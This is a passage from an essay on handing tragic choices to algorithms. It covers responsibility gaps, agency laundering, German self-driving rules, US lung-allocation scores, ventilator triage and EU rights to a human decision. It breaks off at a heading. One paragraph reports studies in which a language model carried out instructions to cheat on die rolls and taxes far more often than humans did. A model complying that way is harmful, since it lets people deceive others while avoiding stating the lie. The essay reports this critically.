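His main example of people who suffer because others delegate decisions to them is Facebook's content moderators, who decide what users may post. This example is not very good, because much of their distress comes from looking at abusive and violent material. A machine could spare them this even if none of their choices were tragic. Handing over a decision also does not remove the distress of carrying it out. American judges under the binding guidelines still had to announce sentences they thought unjust, and somebody would still have to collect the girl from her mother's house.

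### Lotteries, delegation and hidden trade-offs

One of the four objections Danaher answers is that lotteries would do as well, since a die does not suffer either. He accepts this when the claims on each side are evenly balanced, as when sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. But a health service dividing its budget among hospitals has many unequal considerations to weigh, and he thinks machine learning could help with that. A printed table such as the sentencing grid can also weigh unequal considerations without suffering, so the relief he describes does not require machine learning.

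Ezio Di Nucci objects that people cannot get rid of responsibility by delegating. In a version of his example, hospital managers let a machine decide how much to spend on different treatments. They would have been responsible for the result if they had decided themselves, and he sees no reason why using a machine should make them less responsible.

Danaher gives three answers. First, a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not, as when the farmers ask an arbitrator. Second, people who understand how hard tragic choices are should be reluctant to blame anyone for delegating them. Third, perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice even if a person makes it, in which case the managers had little responsibility to begin with.

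The arbitrator is a poor model for the managers' machine. The farmers can leave the decision to him because he takes responsibility for it, and if he divides the field badly, they can demand his reasons. The machine cannot take responsibility, so either the managers still have to answer for the decision or nobody does. Danaher's third reply is more convincing about blame than about giving reasons. It would be cruel to punish a doctor for choosing between two dying patients, but the family of the one who died can reasonably ask her how she chose. If the problem is that people blame doctors too much, they could blame them less without giving the decision to a machine.

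Another objection is that algorithms make tragic choices harder to ignore. A programmer has to state precisely how much each aim counts, for example when different measures of fairness conflict, whereas a judge can leave this vague. Danaher accepts that this can happen and is sometimes good. But he says designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how, and that this may sometimes be better because it relieves people of the burden. He admits that choosing between taking responsibility and delegating is itself a kind of tragic choice. The larger difficulty is that he wants people to be confident that a system deals properly with the competing values before they delegate to it, and they will find this hard if they have deliberately made the system difficult to inspect.

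### Hiding behind a machine

The remaining objection is that organisations could use Danaher's argument as an excuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department whose chair wants to abolish a subject. He could do it himself, but to avoid his colleagues' anger he appoints a committee of people he knows will vote to abolish it. When the subject's supporters complain, he says the committee made the decision.

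Rubel and his co-authors call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. It has five parts, which the director of the child-protection office could easily supply if she wanted to save money on foster care:

1. She is morally responsible for decisions about removing children.
2. She gives a scoring program a part in causing those decisions.
3. She tells people that the program is neutral or reliable.
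4. This hides how much she determined the results, for example by setting a high threshold.
5. As a result, she fails to account for decisions that are her responsibility.

A chair who appoints a committee because he believes in democratic government of the department is not laundering his agency, even if he knows how it will vote. He owes his colleagues an explanation only for appointing it, and he can give an honest one. The director is not laundering hers either if she tells the parents that she set the line and why. Rubel and colleagues give a real case from 2017, when Facebook's advertising system let the news organisation ProPublica target an advertisement at people in an anti-Semitic category. Facebook explained that algorithms had created such categories from what users wrote in their profiles and promised to deal with the problem, but was reluctant to accept responsibility for it.

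Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be responsible for tragic choices, an organisation that delegates one is not laundering responsibility, because there is none to launder. He grants that some will falsely call a choice tragic, and proposes that organisations openly discuss whether a choice is tragic before delegating it. This is a sensible safeguard, but the people who would benefit from calling the choice tragic will often lead the discussion.

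Experiments on cheating give some idea of how machines might help people avoid responsibility. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for what it should report after each roll, choosing a set of honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

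About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write a rule, about half when they chose examples, and only 12 to 16 percent when they set the dial. People therefore cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without stating the lie explicitly.

In other studies, people gave written instructions to human agents or to a language model. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, the human agents complied 42 percent of the time and the model 93 percent. In a game about declaring income for tax, the human agents complied 26 percent of the time and the model 61 percent. Explicitly forbidding the model to cheat at the task reduced its compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models are now old, so newer ones may comply more or less often.

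These experiments provide little direct evidence about tragic choices. Every die roll had one honest report, and participants gained money by misreporting it, whereas the girl's case has no answer that everyone knows to be right. The researchers also did not test whether delegation relieves people who face a hard choice, and Danaher's argument depends on that. The results do matter for how an office delegates. A director with a dial between child safety and cost could cut the foster-care budget without ever saying which children she was willing to leave at risk. Having to write down a threshold would at least make her state where the line is. This seems a reason to prefer explicit rules to the opaque systems that Danaher sometimes favours.

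Some of the people who carry out an office's rules may also refuse an instruction they think is wrong, as Williams's chemist George might. An office that replaces them with machines may lose that check. But a refusal would not show that the instruction was wrong, because two conscientious officers can disagree about whether to remove the girl.

### Sparing people from wrongdoing

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, also think that such gaps can be good, but their argument does not depend on tragic choices or guilt. They imagine a government that can use either officials or an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so either way some people will not get money they are entitled to. If officials decide, it is also bad that someone is responsible for wronging these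 people. Assuming that responsibility gaps exist, using the AI system avoids this second bad thing.

Being responsible for a wrong is bad partly because it can lead to punishment, dismissal or remorse. Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad in itself, and they adapt a case from Victor Tadros to show this. In their version, your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, have died in a fight. One of them attacked the other, who was only defending herself. You would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody else would ever find out and it could make no difference to her now.

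On this view, automation can benefit people who don't know they need it. Smith and Jones screen job applications and reject black applicants because of their race. Smith enjoys it and Jones does it out of habit, so neither feels burdened or faces a dilemma. Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them for their own sake, but Mainz and colleagues think Smith and Jones would have better lives if a machine did the work. Most people would think first of the applicants, whom a fair machine would also help.

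If it is bad for people to be responsible for wrong decisions, it is presumably good for them to be responsible for right ones, and a machine takes that away too. Mainz and colleagues reply with some arithmetic. Suppose that each right decision adds 10 points to the value of an official's life and each wrong one takes 10 away. If officials are right only four times in ten, the average value of a decision to them is

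0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2.

With a machine the average is 0, so the machine is better for them. But few governments would employ officials who were usually wrong. If officials are right nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the machine is worse. At that rate, the machine would be better only if a wrong decision counted more than nine times as much as a right one.

Mainz and colleagues think that wrong decisions can count for more than correct ones. They compare a recruiter who judges two applicants correctly with one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth because of his race. Both have 20 points, but it seems better to be the first. But that example relies on racism, and a conscientious official who makes an honest mistake about one applicant in ten has much less to regret.

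They also consider doctors who would object if a hospital replaced them to protect them from doing wrong. They accept that this paternalism might be reason enough to keep the doctors, since they claim only that avoiding responsibility for wrongs is one reason to automate. That reason is weak in the girl's case. If the reasons do not settle the choice, Hughes does nothing wrong by choosing either option, unless moral failure is sometimes unavoidable, as Lisa Tessman thinks.

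### The person who loses

Danaher describes benefits to the people who would otherwise decide, and so do Mainz and colleagues. Counting these benefits is not disrespectful, since officials' lives matter too. But the girl's parents gain nothing if Hughes sleeps better, nor does an official's clean record help the person who is wrongly refused aid. If the machine decides no better than an official would, that person still goes without the money and may have nobody to apologise to him.

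The farmers who go to an arbitrator do not have this problem, because they both choose to delegate and live with the result. In a public office, one group delegates and another lives with the result. Anyone who argues for sparing those who delegate must therefore show that those who live with the result are no worse off, or that they have agreed to the arrangement. Danaher shows neither. The opaque systems he recommends because they are easier on the people who delegate make things worse for the parents, who cannot find out how the office weighed their daughter's safety against their life together.

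He suggests that if a machine causes serious harm that nobody anticipated, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. That would be useful after an accident, but the harm in a tragic choice is usually expected, and money may be a poor substitute for what the victims have lost.

Kiener offers a better way to keep what is attractive in Danaher's argument. Like Antony Duff, he separates being answerable from being to blame. An office could therefore refuse to blame anyone for a tragic choice and still require a named person to explain it to the family and see that the office makes amends. This would protect Hughes from punishment for a decision with no good answer. It would not give her or the director all the relief Danaher hopes for, because whoever has to face the parents will feel some of the burden of the choice. Danaher could object that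 even this is too much to ask of anyone, but somebody still has to tell the mother why her daughter is not at home, even if a fund pays her fares to visit.

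## From 2017: programmed choices between lives

A public office can usually wait until an officer has read the file, but a self-driving car that is about to hit someone has only a second or two. People must either decide beforehand what the car should do or leave it to whatever the software happens to do. In 2016 the German transport minister asked a commission to draw up ethical rules for such cars. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, and spent ten months on the question. The ministry (BMVI) published their twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

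### What the German commission allowed

Some conflicts were easy to resolve. Under Rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.

Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World’s First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes the commission as saying that these decisions "depend on the actual specific situation", including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, and so cannot be clearly standardised. The commission added that no technical system could replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver who can make moral judgements.

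The commission's reasoning drew on criminal law. A driver who swerves to avoid three people and kills a fourth acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The court decides this afterwards, when it knows what he saw and how little time he had. A programmer has to decide long before the crash, without knowing any of those circumstances. If she programmed every car to kill one person to save three, she would turn an excuse for one driver into a general permission to kill in such cases.

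Under Rule 9, cars may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

This looks inconsistent, because a car that minimises injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare two. The commission answered that the car is programmed before anyone knows who will be in which crash. At that point, a program that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including that of the person the car later hits. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general although it harms a few whom nobody can identify beforehand. Its members did not fully agree on the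 point and asked for more research.

In 2021 the German parliament put part of this into its road traffic law. The accident-avoidance system of a driverless car must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal features.

### Reflexes and policies

Rule 8 credits drivers with more moral judgement than they usually exercise in a crash. A man whose brakes fail in front of a school will usually stamp on the pedal and wrench the wheel without comparing the lives at stake, and afterwards he may not know why he went left. So in most crashes a program would not replace a moral judgement, because the driver would not have made one.

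In New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin compares a human driver who swerves into another car with a self-driving car that does the same. We may forgive the human driver because he panicked, but the self-driving car is doing what people scripted or trained it to do. Lin thinks this makes the result look more like premeditated injury, which both ethics and the law treat more harshly. But deciding in advance also has an advantage, because people can debate a policy before it hurts anyone, which they can't do with a reflex.

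Manufacturers cannot avoid the problem by having no policy. If they program a car only to brake in its lane, they have chosen that it will hit whoever is in the lane when it cannot stop in time.

Lin's best example involves ordinary driving rather than a crash. A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a lorry on one side and a small car on the other. It could stay in the centre of its lane, keep away from the lorry because the lorry is dangerous, or keep away from the small car because the people in it are more vulnerable. All three are defensible. But giving the lorry more room shifts some of the risk to the people in the small car, who have not agreed to this and do not know about it. Rule 8 offers little help here, because the engineers must choose some position, and each carries slightly different chances of injury.

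The commission did recognise that this changes who has to answer for accidents. Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* quotes it as saying that accountability "shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators" and to the bodies that make policy and legal decisions.

### Asking forty million times

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) asked the public how driverless cars should choose between lives. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, with different characters dying in each case. Each session had thirteen such choices. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected about 39.6 million decisions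 from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. The researchers sorted countries into three groups by their answers. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, than in the Western group of North American and many European countries. It was strongest in the Southern group, which consisted mostly of Latin American countries, plus France and some territories with French ties. People there also cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women and the physically fit.

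These answers do not show how a car should behave. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men. The website also made them pick a victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people choose to treat the two sides equally, most did so when the sides differed in features such as age or sex. The original figures may therefore show which way people lean when forced to choose, rather than what policy they want.

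Better sampling would not solve the larger problem that a survey of preferences cannot show which ones manufacturers should follow. Visitors also tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and hardly anyone thinks manufacturers should program that in. Anyone who accepts the preference for saving more people but rejects the preference for high status needs a reason from outside the survey. Awad and colleagues did not claim that governments should follow the results. They noted that Rule 9 conflicts with the widespread preference for sparing the young, and thought that officials who go against strong public feeling should be ready to explain why.

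### The committee in Seattle

Doctors have more time to decide than drivers do, and in the 1960s a hospital in Seattle had a group of people choose which patients to treat. Belding Scribner had developed a way to keep patients with kidney failure alive through regular dialysis, but there were far more patients than machines. Doctors first ruled out those who were medically unsuitable. A committee of seven then chose from the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

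Shana Alexander described their work in *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies* (1962), an article for *Life* magazine. They had no formula, but considered each patient's age, marriage, children, income, education, occupation and likely future contribution. In one discussion, a member argued that they had to consider whether the patients' widows could remarry, which would be easier with three children than with six. Another objected that favouring men who had not provided for their families would penalise those who had.

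The committee relied on personal judgement, which may be what a tragic choice needs, but critics thought that it was choosing people like its own members. David Sanders, a psychiatrist, and Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor, wrote in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. A committee with no stated criteria can hardly avoid favouring people like its members, even if they are all conscientious. The members seem to have felt the weight of the choice, but they were anonymous, so patients they turned down could not ask them why or hold them to account.

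In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure, and the kind of choice the committee had made largely disappeared. Funding could not end the shortage of donated organs in the same way.

### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Lung transplantation in the United States now works very differently from the Seattle committee. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, gives each patient a score for each pair of lungs. OPTN (2021) explained that this single score would replace hard boundaries with a combination of many factors. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) have applied since May 2026, and they share out 100 points:

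- *Urgency*, up to 23.61 points. The formula is ((25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24) × 23.61, where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant.
- *Survival after the transplant*, up to 23.61 points. The formula is (s/1826) × 23.61, where s is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the five years after the operation.
- *Biology*, up to 14.17 points, for patients who can accept few donors because of their blood type, antibodies or height.
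- *Access*, up to 23.61 points. Of these, 18.89 go to patients who joined the list before they were 18, and 4.72 to people who have themselves donated an organ.
- *Placement efficiency*, up to 15 points, for being near the donor's hospital.

Suppose two adults, Nora and Leo, could both use the lungs of a donor with blood type O. Nora can expect to live 210 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,300 days of the five years after one. She has blood type O, and her hospital is 600 nautical miles from the donor's. Leo can expect 310 days without a transplant and 1,500 after one. He has blood type A, and his hospital is 50 nautical miles away. They are equally tall, and neither has troublesome antibodies or has donated an organ, so these factors make no difference between them.

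Nora's urgency points are ((25^0.425 − 1) / 24) × 23.61, or about 2.9. For distance, a hospital 600 nautical miles away gets 65 percent of the efficiency points and one 50 miles away gets 98 percent. The first two columns of figures show the current scores, and the last two show the scores under the weights used before May 2026, when efficiency was worth 10 points.

| | Nora, current | Leo, current | Nora, efficiency at 10 | Leo, efficiency at 10 |
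|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.8 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 9.8 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Total | 34.2 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 31.3 |

Leo is now ahead, but Nora would lead if the same two patients were scored with an efficiency weight of 10. This comparison understates the reform's effect, because OPTN made the distance scale steeper at the same time. Under the old scale and weights, Nora would have led by about 2.6 points.

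The shape of a formula can matter as much as its weight. Urgency and survival have equal weights, but most of the urgency points go to people very close to death, so a patient expected to live for half of the next year without a transplant gets only a sixth of them. A patient expected to live for half of the five years after a transplant gets half of the survival points. As a result, Nora gets 2.3 more urgency points than Leo because she is expected to die sooner without a transplant, while he gets 2.6 more survival points because he is expected to live longer after one.

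A seventeen-year-old with Leo's prognosis would score far higher than either of them. The German commission ruled out distinctions by age for cars, whereas OPTN makes youth one of the largest items in the score. There may be good reasons to treat cars and transplants differently, but those reasons can't be found by calculation.

### Who chose the weights

The original weights came out of a long public process. In 2020 OPTN asked the transplant community to compare the factors in pairs, such as urgency against survival, and published the answers (OPTN 2020). The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online tool that let users change the weights and see how the order of patients changed. Valapour and colleagues explain that repeated exercises of this kind produced weights for biology and access, but that OPTN's lung committee wanted more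 analysis of the other weights. In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, summarised in Physician's Weekly, the new kind of score reduced deaths on the waiting list by 36 to 47 percent compared with the system it would replace. The reduction was larger when efficiency had less weight.

The score came into use in March 2023. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, pointed to a rise in lungs going to patients out of order. In 2024 the local organisations that offer organs to hospitals skipped people on the list for about 15 percent of lungs. Patients were therefore not treated uniformly, even though the score ranked them uniformly. One reason may be the time it takes to follow the list. A member of the lung committee calculated that going through the first twenty patients could take at least eleven hours, because each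 hospital has an hour to reply and then half an hour for each of its patients. Giving more points to nearby patients would put fewer hospitals at the top of the list.

The lung committee met on 17 November 2025. According to the summary in OPTN (2025), twelve members recommended leaving the efficiency score unchanged for now, partly because skipping was already declining. When asked which change they would choose if they had to make one, nine picked the 15-point version and three abstained. The simulations suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and for short patients, who are more often women. Three days later the Board adopted the 15-point version as an emergency measure by a vote of 30 to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

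Public comment opened only on 20 May 2026, about two weeks after the new weights took effect (OPTN, 2026). In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one man wrote that he had almost died waiting for his transplant and that patients like him would die under the new weights. Two doctors from Tampa argued that older people with scarred lungs already lose points for their shorter expected survival and would now lose more because they often need lungs from far away. Another commenter suggested that if efficiency had to have 15 points, the extra five should come only from the points for children. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' organisation, campaigned against the change with the main international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, which said the Board had not shown that the remedy would work.

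HRSA had an argument too, since a patient's place on the list means little if local organisations can skip whomever they like, however carefully people chose the weights. Its representative told the committee that organ allocation should be orderly and not arbitrary. But the committee could reasonably have preferred to enforce the existing order before changing it, especially when some patients would lose their places because of the change.

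### Points for a ventilator

In early 2020 hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, the kind of shortage Danaher had in mind when he defended leaving some tragic choices to machines. Many American rationing plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, in which doctors score six organ systems from 0 to 4 by how badly each is failing. In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Douglas White and Bernard Lo proposed converting the SOFA score into 1 to 4 points, then adding 2 points if the patient had another disease that substantially reduced long-term survival, or 4 if it was likely to cause death within a year. Patients with fewer points would get higher priority.

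Suppose a woman has a SOFA score of 7, which gives her 2 points, and serious chronic heart disease, which adds 2. A man has a SOFA score of 10, which gives him 3 points, and no other disease. He gets the ventilator because his total of 3 is lower than her 4. She is more likely to survive the infection, but the scheme favours him because he is expected to live longer if he recovers.

Disability organisations objected to this use of long-term survival and to details of SOFA. Part of the score depends on how well a patient speaks and moves, so someone with a lifelong disability may seem sicker than they are. Some plans were cruder. For example, Alabama's older guidelines suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. The state withdrew them in April 2020 after a federal civil rights investigation.

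A scheme can also treat groups unequally without mentioning them. Poor people have more chronic disease, often because of how they have had to live and work, and a scheme that counts such disease against them disadvantages them again. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for black patients, which would have moved some of them down the list by mistake. Better statistics could correct that mistake but not settle whether long-term survival should count. A lottery would avoid these objections, but more people would probably die.

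### The German triage rulings

In March 2020, German medical associations recommended that doctors performing triage give priority to the patients with the best chance of surviving treatment. The recommendations listed frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor chance. Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had failed to protect them when it left such decisions to doctors. They were not challenging a decision that any doctor had made.

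The court held on 16 December 2021 that parliament had breached the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. It did not object to considering a patient's chance of surviving the present illness. But it saw a risk that hurried doctors would assume a disabled person's chance was poor, and the associations' non-binding recommendations did not remove that risk. The court required parliament to act but left it considerable freedom in choosing how.

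In late 2022 parliament amended the Infection Protection Act so that doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. They could not count age, disability or frailty against anyone, and could consider another illness only if it considerably reduced that short-term chance. Two experienced specialists had to agree, and if they did not, a third decided. If a patient had a disability, they also had to consult someone with relevant expertise. Doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance. Parliament set these criteria without a points system and left people to apply them.

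Emergency and intensive-care doctors then brought their own complaints. They objected particularly to the last rule, because it could force them to let a patient with good prospects die while another with very poor prospects stayed on the machine. They also argued that such decisions were part of their professional responsibility.

The court decided in their favour on 23 September 2025 and published the decision in November. It held that the freedom to practise a profession protects doctors' decisions about whether and how to treat patients, and that the federal parliament had restricted this freedom without the power to do so. Parliament can legislate to fight infectious diseases, but these rules dealt with a consequence of a pandemic and would not have contained one. The court declared the rules void without deciding whether their content was right, so the ruling does not put medical discretion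 above equal treatment. The 2021 ruling still requires legal protection for disabled patients, and providing it is now up to the sixteen German states.

The first group of complainants feared what a doctor might assume about them if the law gave no guidance, while the second group, the doctors, feared having to carry out a choice they could not defend to their patient. A rule with exceptions for judgement cannot fully satisfy both groups, because doctors could misuse any such exception.

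### Voting for a weight

The people who set weights in public can reasonably claim to have taken responsibility for the results. When OPTN's Board raised the weight for efficiency to 15 points, it published the formulas and recorded the vote. It had seen simulations showing which groups might lose, and it arranged for monthly figures on deaths and transplants by age, blood type and height. The change expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts it permanently. The Seattle committee did none of this, though its members considered every patient personally.

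Nora may still say that nobody on the Board has considered *her*. Her doctors can ask a review board for an exception if they think the score misrepresents her condition. But if the score describes her correctly, she loses the lungs by 0.8 points because the Board wanted shorter journeys and fewer skipped patients. Like the director of the child-protection office, the Board can explain its policy but cannot say that anyone compared her with Leo.

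It is unclear how much such a comparison would add. If a doctor had studied both files and chosen Leo because he lived nearer, Nora would have lost for the same reason, and the doctor might have decided differently the next day. Someone who agrees with Susienka would reply that the doctor could at least have acknowledged what Nora lost by the choice. The doctor who tells Nora that the lungs have gone to someone else can still acknowledge her loss, but did not make the choice.

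The German commission's argument about timing supports the Board less well than it supports programming cars. A driver can accept a program that lowers everyone's risk because he does not know whether he will be the person the car hits. Nora already knew her blood type and where her hospital was when the Board voted. The disabled people who went to the German court likewise knew which side of a triage rule they would probably be on. Nobody can tell them that they would have agreed to the rule beforehand for their own sake, so they have a stronger claim to a hearing before others adopt it.

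*Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* describes ways of giving them one. Citizens' juries study an issue and deliberate before reaching a conclusion. In other methods, the people affected help to set the points. OPTN did something like the latter in 2020. In 2025 it changed the resulting weights by emergency vote and asked for comments six months later. Both sets of weights treat patients with the same recorded features alike, but the Board can give Nora a much better account of how it arrived at the first set.

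## From 2018: legal rights to a human decision, and what human reviewers do

Nora's doctors can ask a review board to reconsider her score. Since May 2018, European law has given people a broader right of this kind, which covers decisions by companies as well as public bodies. It rests on the assumption that a person reviewing a machine's decision will exercise judgement. Researchers have since tested that assumption, with mixed results.

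### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The idea dates back at least to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, connects the right with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

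An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third situations, the organisation must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

In the EU, the invented child-protection office would need a law authorising its scoring rule, because the girl's parents have no contract with the office and would be unlikely to consent. A GDPR recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child", but recitals are not binding by themselves.

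Article 22 only loosely matches the argument for a human decider. It covers many decisions that involve no open value conflict, such as an automatic refusal to lend to someone who plainly cannot repay. But it would probably not apply to a clerk who worked out the girl's score by hand and followed the same rule.

In *SCHUFA*, the case that widened Article 22, a lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. It gave her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

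The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it did not know how the score was calculated. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

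After this judgment, whether a score counts as advice or as a decision depends on what people do with it. Allegheny County's supervisors often overrode the screening tool's flag, so its score would probably still count as advice. If they had accepted the flag 98 percent of the time, a court following *SCHUFA* might have called the same tool's score a decision.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used the data. A formula alone would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. The girl's parents might learn from such an explanation that she would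 have scored 14 without the second report of bruises, but they would still not know why the threshold was 15.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that this would move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar objection. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May by the member states, restored the wording of a right, but a recital still allowed a company to automate a contract decision that a human could also take. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council agreed its position on 21 October. Negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position, according to The Brussels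 Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Duties to keep a person involved

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, courts and benefit offices use. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a deal in May to postpone them. Most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

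At the end of its 2026 session, California's legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it would impose notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The new bill went to him in September and would take effect on 1 July 2027 if he signed it, according to the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

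Each of these laws must distinguish a person who makes a decision from one who merely approves an automated decision. British law treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had shut several drivers out of its app for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

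### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered four reasons for a general right to have a human decide: humans might be more accurate, the people affected might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, machines might fail to treat people as individuals, and automated decisions might harm others besides the person they concern. Huq thought none of these supported a general right. The research that Paul Meehl began casts doubt on the claim that humans are more accurate, and officials, like machines, generalise from past cases, often without noticing.

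Instead, Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A forecast is well calibrated if, among a hundred children it rates at a 30 percent risk of injury, about thirty are injured. Huq wanted the right to also cover fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

This works better for loans than for the girl's case. A lender mainly wants to know who will repay, so a court can compare the forecasts with who repaid. But two child-protection offices could use the same perfectly calibrated model and one could set its threshold at 10 and the other at 18.

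The best reply to Huq's second reason is that a person at a hearing can respond to what the official seems to think important. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Letters were not enough, because they do not allow such a response and many recipients could not write well. In a hearing, the mother could notice that Hughes was worried about the evenings and explain that the girl spends them at her grandmother's.

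Trystan Goetze describes a similar problem with loans in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. A student who visits a bank can tell the adviser about her studies and ask about student offers, but she can't do this online if the form has no box for it. She can also ask the adviser the reasons for his decision, and complain to his manager if they are bad.

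Part of this argument is weaker now that a language model can read whatever the student writes and reply to it. A bank could also add a box to the form. But the student also wants what she said to be considered by someone who has the power to change the decision and will be bound by the answer.

Hughes's explanation can be useful even if it isn't what really moved her, because it commits her to something others can test. Huq can rightly object that people often invent their reasons afterwards, and Hughes may have done so. But if she writes that she removed the girl because nobody could watch her in the evenings, the parents can show that the grandmother does, and Hughes then has to change the decision or find a better reason. They can also hold her to that reason if she treats the next family differently.

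This reply supports a narrower right than the one Huq attacked. The parents need a person who will listen to them and answer them before the office takes their daughter, or very soon afterwards in an emergency. They do not need a person to have made the first decision. A computer could sort all the referrals, and families who accepted the result would never have to speak to anyone.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

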